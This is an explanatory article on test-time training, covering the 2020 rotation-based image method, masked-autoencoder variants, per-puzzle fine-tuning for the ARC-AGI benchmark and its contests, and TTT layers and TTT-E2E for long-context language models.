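# Test-Time Training: Updating Model Weights on Each Input at Inference

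## What is test-time training, and how did the first version work?

Test-time training (TTT) is a family of machine-learning methods that change a model's weights during use by briefly training it on the input it has just received or on data derived from that input. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) named the approach in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* and tried it on image classifiers, to help them handle noisy, blurred or otherwise unfamiliar pictures. Researchers now also use the name for quite different procedures, such as per-task fine-tuning and TTT layers. In per-task fine-tuning, a language model trains on the worked examples of a single puzzle. TTT layers store information from the network's input in their own weights.

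### Training, inference and adaptation

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss describes how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. A gradient step uses this to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with the size of the step set by a number called the learning rate. Ordinary training repeats this many thousands of times on labelled examples and then stops. At inference, or "test time", the model answers new inputs with its weights fixed, or "frozen".

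A frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after training, works well while new inputs resemble its training data. Even a modest distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use, can sharply reduce its accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labels 76.1% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, but only 18% of artificially corrupted copies, according to figures cited in *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026). Engineers can add corrupted pictures to the training set, but they have to guess in advance which corruptions will turn up. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) argues for test-time training on the grounds that a frozen model must be prepared for every possible input, although only one of those possibilities will occur, and that this limits how well it can handle any one of them.

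A new input arrives without its correct answer, so there is no ordinary loss to reduce. Self-supervised tasks avoid this problem because their correct answers come from the input itself. For example, if a program rotates a photograph by 90 degrees and a network has to predict the angle, the correct answer is known without a human label.

A model can also adapt without changing its weights. Large language models do this through in-context learning, in which they pick up a pattern from examples or instructions in the prompt. The effect disappears when that text is removed. A temporary weight update lasts only for the current input. The system trains, answers and then restores the original weights. If the update is persistent, the system keeps the changes, so later answers depend partly on what the model processed earlier.

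Training a model for particular test data is a much older idea than deep learning. In local learning, described in Bottou and Vapnik's *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992), a program fits a separate model for each test input, using the training examples most similar to it. Bottou recalls in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that this method beat all previous systems on a character-recognition benchmark but was "quite slow". Transductive learning, which Thorsten Joachims applied to text classification in 1999, uses the unlabelled test data while fitting the classifier. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) notes that this approach usually needs many test examples at once, while TTT often needs only one.

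### The 2020 method

Sun and colleagues built a Y-shaped network. Its stem is a shared feature extractor, a stack of layers that turns an image into a list of internal features. Two branches take those features as input. The main branch classifies the object in the image. The self-supervised branch predicts which rotation was applied to the image, out of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

Training covers both tasks at once, on the same images. Write $\theta_e$ for the weights of the shared extractor, $\theta_m$ for those of the main branch and $\theta_s$ for those of the rotation branch. With $n$ training images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, joint training solves

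$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big]$$

where $l_m$ is the classification loss and $l_s$ the rotation loss. The label $y_i$ appears only in $l_m$. That is what makes the next stage possible: when a test image $x$ arrives without a label, the system can still compute $l_s$ and reduce it by adjusting the extractor,

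$$\theta_e^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_e}\ l_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

It then classifies $x$ with the adjusted extractor $\theta_e^{*}$ and the unchanged main branch $\theta_m$. The main branch may give a different answer because it now receives different features.

In practice, training only approximates the minimum. The standard version makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, takes ten gradient steps on them at a learning rate of 0.001, and classifies the image. It then resets the extractor to the jointly trained weights before the next image.

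The online version takes a single step per image and keeps the updated weights, so the extractor used on the hundredth image has also been updated on the previous ninety-nine. This adds the assumption that successive images come from the same distribution or from one that changes smoothly. Frames from a camera in thickening fog would meet this assumption, but a random mixture of fog, noise and blur would not.

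Sun and colleagues estimate that the standard version is slower than plain prediction by a factor of twice the batch size times the number of steps, so ten steps on batches of 32 copies would take 640 times as long. They suggest skipping the training for images whose rotation loss is already below a threshold. About 80% of their test images fell below it, and the other 20% included most of the misclassified ones. In preliminary trials, one larger step also did almost as well as ten small ones.

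### What the experiments found

The main tests used CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the test images of two standard datasets. The experiments compared TTT with a plain classifier and with the jointly trained network, both with their weights fixed at test time. Training a classifier to predict rotations makes it somewhat more robust even without test-time updates, so only the comparison with the jointly trained network isolates the effect of the updates.

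The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for the two corruption benchmarks are averages over all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, computed from the error rates and accuracies that Sun and colleagues list for each one.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | VID-Robust, 7 classes | VID-Robust, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, frozen | 65.4 | 13.4 | 41.4 | 62.7 |
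| Joint training, frozen | 66.7 | 14.4 | 42.4 | 63.5 |
| Standard TTT | 69.0 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Online TTT | 79.6 | 33.7 | 45.4 | 64.3 |

On the corrupted images, standard TTT adds about two points of accuracy to joint training. The gain is small but consistent, appearing for all 15 corruptions on both benchmarks. The large gains came from the online version, which by the end of a run had updated its weights on thousands of images with the same corruption at the same severity. On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise, accuracy was 2.1% with joint training, 3.1% with standard TTT and 26.3% with online TTT. On several corruptions, online accuracy was still rising towards the end of the 50,000 images. On glass blur, however, online TTT scored 6.6%, the same as the plain classifier.

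Neither version lost much accuracy on clean images. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the error rate was 8.9% for the plain classifier, 8.1% with joint training, 7.9% with standard TTT and 8.2% with online TTT.

VID-Robust consists of frames from 1,109 short video clips, on which classifiers trained on still photographs tend to do badly. For seven classes that also occur in CIFAR-10, the researchers shrank the frames to CIFAR size and reused their CIFAR-10 model unchanged. Standard TTT raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 45.2%, and the online version, which keeps the weight changes from one input to the next, added only another 0.2 points. With the ImageNet model and all 30 classes, standard TTT raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Video clips of assorted objects presumably have less in common than ten thousand pictures with the same kind of noise, which would explain why the online version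 adds so little here.

Sun and colleagues also compared online TTT with unsupervised domain adaptation by self-supervision, which trains on the labelled training images and the entire unlabelled test set at the same time, also using rotation prediction. Online TTT has access to each test image only when it arrives, yet it had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C. Its error was higher on contrast and much higher on impulse noise, which scatters stray bright and dark pixels (30.6% against 20.8%). Sun and colleagues do not explain these two results, but they attribute the other 13 to the fact that domain adaptation must find features that work for both clean and corrupted images, while TTT can discard its features for clean images.

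### Why predicting rotations can help, and when it cannot

Nobody wants a better rotation predictor for its own sake. The update is useful only if the change that lowers the rotation loss happens to lower the classification loss too. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the rotation gradient, the effect on the main loss is approximately

$$l_m(\theta-\eta\nabla l_s)\ \approx\ l_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle$$

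The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The step lowers the main classification loss when the inner product is positive, raises it when the inner product is negative, and barely changes it when the inner product is near zero. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth, convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima). If the inner product exceeds some positive threshold, one sufficiently small step will reduce the main loss on that input.

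Deep networks are not convex, so the theorem does not cover the models in the experiments. The researchers measured the inner product on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C and compared it with the improvement from TTT. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. This is good evidence that agreement between the gradients determines how much TTT helps, at least for this network and this family of corruptions.

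The VID-Robust results show that the rotation task agrees with classification when both rely on the same features. Finding a dog's head and legs helps a network tell whether the dog is upside down and also helps identify it as a dog. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% with joint training to 21.6% with standard TTT, and accuracy on ships rose from 66.7% to 77.8%. Accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which give away the angle, and when a plane is against open sky, even a person often cannot tell whether the picture has been turned. In both cases, the rotation task does not help the extractor learn about airplanes.

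In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that rotation-based TTT reduced the number of correct answers on ImageNet classes that look much the same from every angle, typically animals such as frogs and lizards photographed from above. They also criticised the 2020 theory, which Sun had helped develop, as "intuitive but shallow", since it does not identify a task whose gradients will agree with those of the main task on an unknown distribution. A system in use also cannot check whether the gradients agree for a given image, because computing the gradient of the classification loss requires the label.

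Joint training does not guarantee that the two tasks' gradients agree either. *MT3* (2021) replaced rotation prediction with a task based on BYOL, a method that trains a network to produce similar representations of two altered views of the same picture. Without test-time updates, the jointly trained model was on average 7.3 points more accurate than its rotation-based counterpart. But updating it at test time lowered its accuracy by 0.5% on average, and ten steps lowered it more than one did. A task that helps a model learn features during training can therefore still be a poor choice for adjusting them at test time. To make the gradients less likely to conflict, *CTA* (2025) trains separate networks for the two tasks and then aligns their features.

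### Masked autoencoders and later evaluations

Gandelsman and colleagues kept the Y-shaped design but changed the task to masked autoencoding, in which the model cuts an image into patches, hides most of them (here 75%) and learns to fill in the missing pixels. This works for a frog seen from above as well as for a street scene, because neighbouring regions of natural images nearly always carry information about each other. At test time, the system takes 20 gradient steps on reconstructing the test image, classifies it, and resets the weights.

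The researchers also changed the training recipe. They took an extractor trained only to reconstruct images, froze it, and trained the classification branch on top. Fine-tuning both together gave better average results without TTT but worked poorly with it, because the extractor specialised in recognition during training, and the test-time steps then pulled it back towards reconstruction and erased features the classifier relied on.

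Test-time training raised average accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C from 32.1% to 43.3%, computed from the reported results for each corruption, with a gain on all 15 corruptions. The fine-tuned frozen model averaged 34.4%, so the advantage over the better frozen model is about nine points. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and origami, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 38.9%. The model achieved these gains without accumulating updates across images, which makes them much more impressive than the two or three points gained by the standard 2020 version, although the network was also far larger.

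They explain statistically why this works. A frozen model is biased towards its training data, while a model trained from scratch on a single picture would be too erratic. Taking a few training steps from the trained weights is a compromise between the two. For a simplified linear model, they proved that giving the test input some weight is better on average than giving it none. They also state that reconstruction may not produce useful features for other tasks or other shifts. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) still uses rotation, for TTT in language models that also take images.

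Recent evaluations in vision have mostly examined test-time adaptation, a wider family of methods that adjust a trained classifier to unlabelled test data, usually without a second branch or joint training, so they bear on the 2020 method only indirectly. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran three such methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. TENT, which takes gradient steps that make the model's predictions more confident, improved on the frozen model by 13.3 points on average, but did worse than it on 6 conditions. The other two methods did worse on 7 each. The losses were small, about one point for TENT at the mildest change in brightness, and clustered in mild corruptions where the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate.

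One of the three methods takes no gradient steps and only recomputes the averages and spreads that certain layers use to rescale their signals. It gained 12.2 points, so most of the benefit of adaptation on this benchmark did not require training. The study tested only one model on one benchmark, and it processed images in batches of 200 with the same corruption, which standard TTT does not need.

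*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods on models that match images with text, chiefly CLIP. TPT, an early method that tunes the text prompt for each image and leaves the network's weights unchanged, raised average accuracy on ten specialised datasets from 55.8% to 57.8%. But it also roughly doubled calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, from 5.7% to 11.3%. Most later methods were little or no more accurate than TPT under the same conditions. On a version of CLIP already trained to resist deliberately misleading images, all but one of the single-image methods tested lowered accuracy.

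## How did training on each puzzle come to lead the 2024 ARC Prize?

Hardt and Sun applied test-time training to language models in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2024). For each input, their system retrieves the most similar texts from a collection and fine-tunes the model on them. This resembles Bottou and Vapnik's local learning, except that training starts from a pretrained network. Their method needs no side task such as rotation prediction, because a language model already learns by predicting the next piece of text.

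Retrieval helps only if the collection contains something similar. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained instead on the worked examples that come with a task. They tested this mainly on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to be unlike anything the solver has seen.

### The puzzles and the contest

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, usually shows three to five pairs of input and output grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. One unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver must work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

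The 2024 ARC Prize tested entries on 100 private puzzles. Each entry had to finish the whole set in less than 12 hours on a single P100 graphics processor, without an internet connection. Contestants therefore could not call a commercial model such as GPT-4o, and they had about seven minutes per puzzle for both training and prediction.

### Training on one puzzle

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs, A, B and C. Each input grid contains several blue shapes, and the largest one turns red in the output. The model reads the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

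Akyürek and colleagues first make practice puzzles from the three pairs by holding out one pair at a time. For example, the model sees A and B and has to predict the output of C, then sees A and C and has to predict the output of B. The researchers make more puzzles by reordering the visible pairs, flipping or rotating every grid, or swapping colours throughout the puzzle. If blue becomes green everywhere, the largest green shape turns red, which is a new puzzle with the same logic. They cap the set at 250.

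When C is held out, the model minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y_C\mid x_A,y_A,x_B,y_B,x_C)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_B\mid x_A,y_A,x_B)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are input and output grids and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct grid. The second term also trains the model to predict B after seeing only A. There is no term for A, since nobody could infer the rule without seeing at least one example.

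Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ stays fixed, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices (not the example pairs) that training adjusts. The rank $r$ sets how narrow they are. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 128, which the researchers used, $B$ and $A$ together hold about one million. Two passes through 250 practice puzzles, in batches of two, take 250 gradient steps.

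The adapted model then solves the real test input several times, under rotations and flips and with the examples in different orders. The system undoes each transformation to make the answers comparable. It keeps the three most frequent answers from each transformation, holds a second vote among them and submits the top two. It then discards the adapter, and the next puzzle starts from the original weights.

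The example pairs include their correct outputs, so the model can train on the same kind of problem it has to solve, without the substitute task that the 2020 method for images needed. It can still fail by learning a rule that fits the three examples but not the test input.

### Results on ARC and on language tasks

Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on synthetic puzzles. The fine-tuned model solved 18.3% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with its weights frozen. Fine-tuning it again on each puzzle, and using the transformations and voting at prediction time, raised this to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% on a model from another team, BARC, which had scored 39.3% with its own version of test-time training.

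Adding BARC's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's results table), about the same as the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, whose puzzles the organisers keep hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data. They acknowledge that Llama may have seen the public puzzles during its original training.

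The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing one part at a time, using a model with 1 billion parameters on 80 of the public puzzles. They put percent signs beside some of the results, but the numbers are counts of puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, frozen | 5 |
| Full per-task fine-tuning | 29 |
| Loss on the held-out output only | 26 |
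| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Each pair as a separate training example | 18 |
| No flips, rotations or other transformations | 13 |

So the format of the training data mattered a great deal. Training on separate pairs teaches the model to map specific inputs to specific outputs, while the held-out format gives it practice at inferring a rule from the other examples. The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate on these 80 puzzles, which may somewhat inflate the full recipe's score.

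They then tried per-task fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tasks, with ten worked examples for each. Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, scored 40.9% without examples and 50.5% with the ten examples in its prompt. Training on those examples and keeping them in the prompt raised accuracy to 57.8%. Training on each example separately gave only 51.5%, so the held-out format mattered here too.

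Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by at least two points on two. Dyck Languages, in which the model has to close a sequence of brackets correctly, had one of the largest gains. On Boolean Expressions, in which the model has to decide whether a logical formula is true or false, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that weight updates help more with regular patterns than with step-by-step calculation, but they leave the question open.

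On BIG-Bench Hard, a single adapter shared by all tasks did better than a separate adapter for each task, the reverse of the result on ARC. The language tasks have written instructions that make them easy to tell apart, and some of the tasks teach related skills. ARC puzzles all look alike to the model, so training on many at once can push the same weights in conflicting directions.

### The 2024 contest

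MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole, had been training on individual ARC puzzles since 2023, before Akyürek and colleagues did. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) describe their approach as "incorporating on-the-fly NN [neural network] training at test time". During the 2024 contest, the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5%, which MindsAI achieved. The prize rules required teams to publish their solutions, and MindsAI did not, so first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5%.

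The ARChitects also trained a language model further on each puzzle's examples. According to Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the program then built up possible output grids piece by piece and abandoned any whose probability fell below a threshold. It then ranked the finished grids by the probability the model gave them across several versions of the puzzle, such as rotated ones. This should favor correct answers, which are more likely than lucky guesses to remain plausible after a rotation.

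Both systems use transduction, which in this contest means predicting the output grid without first writing down a rule. The organisers found that no transduction system with frozen weights had scored above 11%. That figure presumably refers to hidden puzzles, since Akyürek and colleagues' frozen model scored 18.3% on public puzzles. The systems on either side of the large gap between 11% and 55.5% differ in much more than whether they update their weights.

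### How much of the gain comes from the weight updates?

The frozen model had already trained on synthetic data, so that data cannot explain the jump from 18.3% to 47.1%. Better earlier training does help, as the higher score on BARC's model shows, but more synthetic data is not always better. Akyürek and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write 6,426 puzzle generators. Their model did better after per-task fine-tuning when they left the generated puzzles out of its earlier training.

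Voting improved the results substantially, but its effect is harder to separate from that of the weight updates. The 47.1% system used both, while the 18.3% system used neither. The full-set results include no system that used only one, so nobody can tell how much of the 28.8-point difference came from each.

BIG-Bench Hard gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers did no preliminary fine-tuning, applied no flips or rotations, and took a single answer from the model each time. The frozen model had the same ten examples in its prompt. The 7.3-point improvement therefore comes from the weight updates. It is much smaller than the gain on ARC, but the tasks were also far more familiar to the model.

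*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, October 2026) is a controlled study that varied the amount of training given to two small networks, neither of them a language model. VARC, introduced in *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu and colleagues, 2026), treats the grids as pictures and has 18 million parameters. TRM has 7 million and refines its answer by running the same layers repeatedly. For each network, the researchers combined five levels of pretraining, including none, with four budgets for training on each test puzzle, and scored every combination on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

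For a puzzle with three example pairs, the network trained on about 15,300 pairs with the small budget and about 300,300 with the large one, counting repeats. Scores were higher with the large budget in all 20 comparisons, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. Each comparison used the same number of transformed versions of the puzzle and the same number of votes for both budgets, so the gains must come from the extra training.

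| Model and pretraining | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| VARC, none | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| VARC, best | 33.1% | 36.8% |
| TRM, none | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| TRM, best | 31.4% | 37.5% |

The table covers the runs with 1,001 versions of each puzzle, and "best" is the pretraining that gave TRM its highest score. Without pretraining, most of the networks' ability came from training on the puzzle being solved, but the extra steps added much less after pretraining. VARC's highest score across all runs, 40.0%, came from a run with 51 versions.

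Every run included some test-time training and voting, so the study measures the effect of more training but not of the first few steps. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also ran each setting only once, so differences of about a point are unreliable. The extra accuracy took much more computing time. With 51 versions per puzzle, VARC needed about two minutes per puzzle on the small budget and almost 29 minutes on the large one, using an A100, a much faster processor than the contest's P100.

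CompressARC, a prize-winning entry in the 2025 paper competition, trains a network on a single puzzle, with no pretraining or outside data. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, puts its score at about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Training on a handful of examples can evidently solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without pretraining, but few of the newer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### Program search and reasoning models

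Other researchers reached similar scores in 2024 with frozen models. In program search, a language model writes many short programs for a puzzle, and the system keeps those that turn every example input into the right output. It then runs one of these programs on the test input to get the answer. One such system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, about six points above Akyürek and colleagues' combined system on the same puzzles. It did not have to meet the contest's limits on hardware and internet access.

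The two approaches tend to solve different puzzles. ARC Prize reports that this held even when the BARC team trained a program writer and a direct predictor on the same data with the same architecture. Per-task fine-tuning narrowed the difference. Akyürek and colleagues found that BARC's direct predictor solved 42.2% of the puzzles its program writer could solve, and 73.5% once they applied their own procedure.

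OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length in text before it answers, scored 82.8% on the public set. This was over 20 points higher than the best combination of per-task fine-tuning and program search, although o3 was far larger and ran outside the contest's limits. Per-task fine-tuning was not the only way to get a high score, but it was particularly well suited to small models on modest hardware.

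### From NVARC to the 2026 results

The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, and gave each entry four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours. The winning score was 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report. The winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers who followed the ARChitects' design. NVARC trained a model of at most 4 billion parameters on 3.26 million augmented samples, then trained a LoRA adapter for each puzzle. NVIDIA credits the result to synthetic data, test-time training and engineering. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, and MindsAI, which still fine-tuned at test time, came third with 12.6%.

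Other methods soon passed these scores. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reached 72.9% on the semi-private set by generating many candidate solutions with commercial models and judging between them. This cost $38.99 per puzzle, almost 200 times as much as NVARC's entry. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combining their program with NVARC's gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

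The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Neither account says which of the four teams, if any, updated weights on each puzzle.

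In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh tested newer approaches within the same hardware limits. They trained NVARC's released model further on 1,920 real puzzles and kept its per-task fine-tuning. It averaged 33.06% on the semi-private set, and adding synthetic puzzles brought no further gain. They also tested two open reasoning models, which work through a puzzle in text before answering. With a program to check the answers against the examples, these scored 44.03% and 56.67%, and Nguyen and Trinh describe no per-task training for either. These results show that a contestant with four L4 processors no longer needed weight updates to beat the 2025 winner. Weight updates may still have helped, since the reasoning models are much larger than NVARC's, with 27 billion and 125 billion parameters against 4 billion.

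## How can a model store what it reads in its weights?

Some forms of test-time training use weight updates to store information from a text rather than to learn the rule of a puzzle. The model changes some of its weights as it reads a long text, so that it can use information from earlier passages when it processes later ones.

Most language models are Transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention to combine information from them. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. It stores the keys and values of all tokens so far, compares the new token's query with every stored key, and averages the values, counting those with the best-matching keys most. This "full attention" loses almost no information about earlier tokens, but each new token requires more comparisons than the last, so the 100,000th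 needs about a hundred times as many as the 1,000th.

A recurrent neural network has a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token. This keeps the computation per token constant, but a long text is hard to fit into that memory. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, the predictions of Mamba, a modern recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while a Transformer's kept improving up to 32,000.

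### The TTT layer

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* starts from the observation that training compresses huge collections of text into a model's weights. A TTT layer applies the same process to a single text. Its memory is a small model $f$ with weights $W$, and the layer trains $f$ to predict each token's value from the token's key.

For a token $x_t$, the layer computes a key $k_t=\theta_K x_t$, a value $v_t=\theta_V x_t$ and a query $q_t=\theta_Q x_t$. It then measures the memory's squared error on this key and value:

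$$E_t(W)=\|f(k_t;W)-v_t\|^2$$

Next, it takes a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce that error:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla E_t(W_{t-1})$$

Finally, it applies the updated memory to the query:

$$z_t=f(q_t;W_t)$$

The output $z_t$ goes on to the rest of the network.

Suppose the memory is a single number $W$ that starts at 0, and $f$ multiplies the key by $W$. The key is 1, the value is 2 and the learning rate is 0.25. The loss is $(W-2)^2$, and its gradient at 0 is −4, so the first step moves the memory to $0+0.25\times4=1$. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is −2 and the memory moves to 1.5. A query of 1 then returns 1.5, which is closer to the stored value of 2 than the 1 it would have returned after the first step.

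These updates to $W$ are the inner loop. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the whole network to predict the next token. It sets $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$, $\theta_Q$, the starting memory $W_0$ and the rest of the network's weights, so that the memory is useful after its inner updates. This requires computing how the result of each inner gradient step depends on these weights, which means taking gradients of gradients. The outer loop also learns the inner loop's training task, which engineers chose by hand in the 2020 image method (rotation prediction).

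During use, only the inner loop runs. The weights it changes are called fast weights, a term Hinton and Plaut used in 1987, and the weights learned in the outer loop are called slow weights. The fast weights return to $W_0$ before the next text.

### From DeltaNet to larger memories

With a linear memory, $f(k)=Wk$, the update becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+2\eta\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

DeltaNet, an earlier recurrent layer, uses this rule. The term in brackets is the difference between the correct value and the one the memory currently returns, so the layer writes only the correction. Computing every gradient at the starting memory $W_0=0$ instead of the current memory gives a simpler design, linear attention. In the example above, linear attention would add 1 each time the pair appeared, giving 1, 2, 3 and so on, while DeltaNet would give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2.

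In a network with 125 million parameters, computing gradients at recently updated weights instead of the starting weights cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 14.05 to 12.35. No other change that the researchers tested helped as much.

Unlike DeltaNet, TTT layers can use a more complex memory. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* tested a linear memory (TTT-Linear) and a two-layer network (TTT-MLP) in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With about 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and a Transformer performed about equally well when trained with the same amount of computation. At 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, both TTT versions predicted text better than Mamba. TTT-MLP had the greater advantage in long texts, but moving its larger memory in and out of the processor was slow.

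Updating after every token is also slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. The researchers therefore computed gradients for 16 tokens at a time. LaCT, a later design, makes one update per chunk of hundreds or thousands of tokens and uses short-window attention for the tokens inside it. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) keeps the large chunks but lets the strength of the update vary from token to token. Its model found a hidden pass-key over 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those it had trained on. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives all layers one shared memory instead of one each. In a model with 760 million parameters and the same total memory, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points to 27.9% on RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks in long artificial texts.

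According to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), Titans and Nested Learning, two designs by Behrouz and colleagues, follow the same key-value principle. Titans adds explicit mechanisms for retaining information.

### TTT-E2E: training on the text itself

In Tandon and colleagues' own method, TTT-E2E, the model keeps training with next-token prediction on the text it is reading, without a key-value loss. This resembles dynamic evaluation, an older technique in which a language model keeps training on the text it is tested on. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, because both loops minimize the loss that measures the model's performance.

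The model is a Transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8K tokens (K stands for roughly a thousand). After each batch of 1K tokens, it takes one gradient step on its errors in predicting them. If $\ell_t(W)$ is the loss on token $t$, and batch $B_i$ contains $b$ tokens, then

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t\in B_i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

A text of 128K tokens therefore takes about 128 updates. The window must be at least as long as a batch, because the weights contain nothing about the current batch until it ends.

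Ordinary training produces weights that predict well as they are, which are not necessarily good weights to start updating from. The outer loop of TTT-E2E therefore minimises the loss that the model incurs while it updates, over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_{t\in B_i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

$W_0$ stands for the starting weights. Learning them in this way is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. To test how much meta-learning matters, the researchers removed attention from a small Transformer, so that it could use only the current token. Test-time updates barely improved this model when its starting weights came from ordinary training, but with meta-learned weights it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention, at least on sequences of 128 tokens.

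A Transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks, because changing the attention layers made training unstable. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned earlier. In a model with 24 blocks, updating the MLPs in one or three blocks gave too little memory for long texts. Six blocks were enough, and twelve did about as well.

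The largest models had 3 billion parameters. As the context grew to 128K tokens, TTT-E2E kept the same small advantage over full attention in test loss, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs, fell behind. TTT-E2E also processed a 128K-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. A model with the same 8K window but no test-time updates had the worst loss at 128K, so the updates make up for the lack of distant attention.

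Weight updates do not explain all of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention, because the model already predicts better in the first 1K tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialise in the beginning of a text because later updates will adapt them to the rest. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) finds that the gap stays about constant over the first 8K tokens instead of growing as context accumulates.

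The model did much worse at finding a particular detail. In the pass-key test, it has to repeat a code hidden in a long, unrelated text. The table shows the share of codes that the 3-billion-parameter models retrieved.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 8K window, no updates | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |

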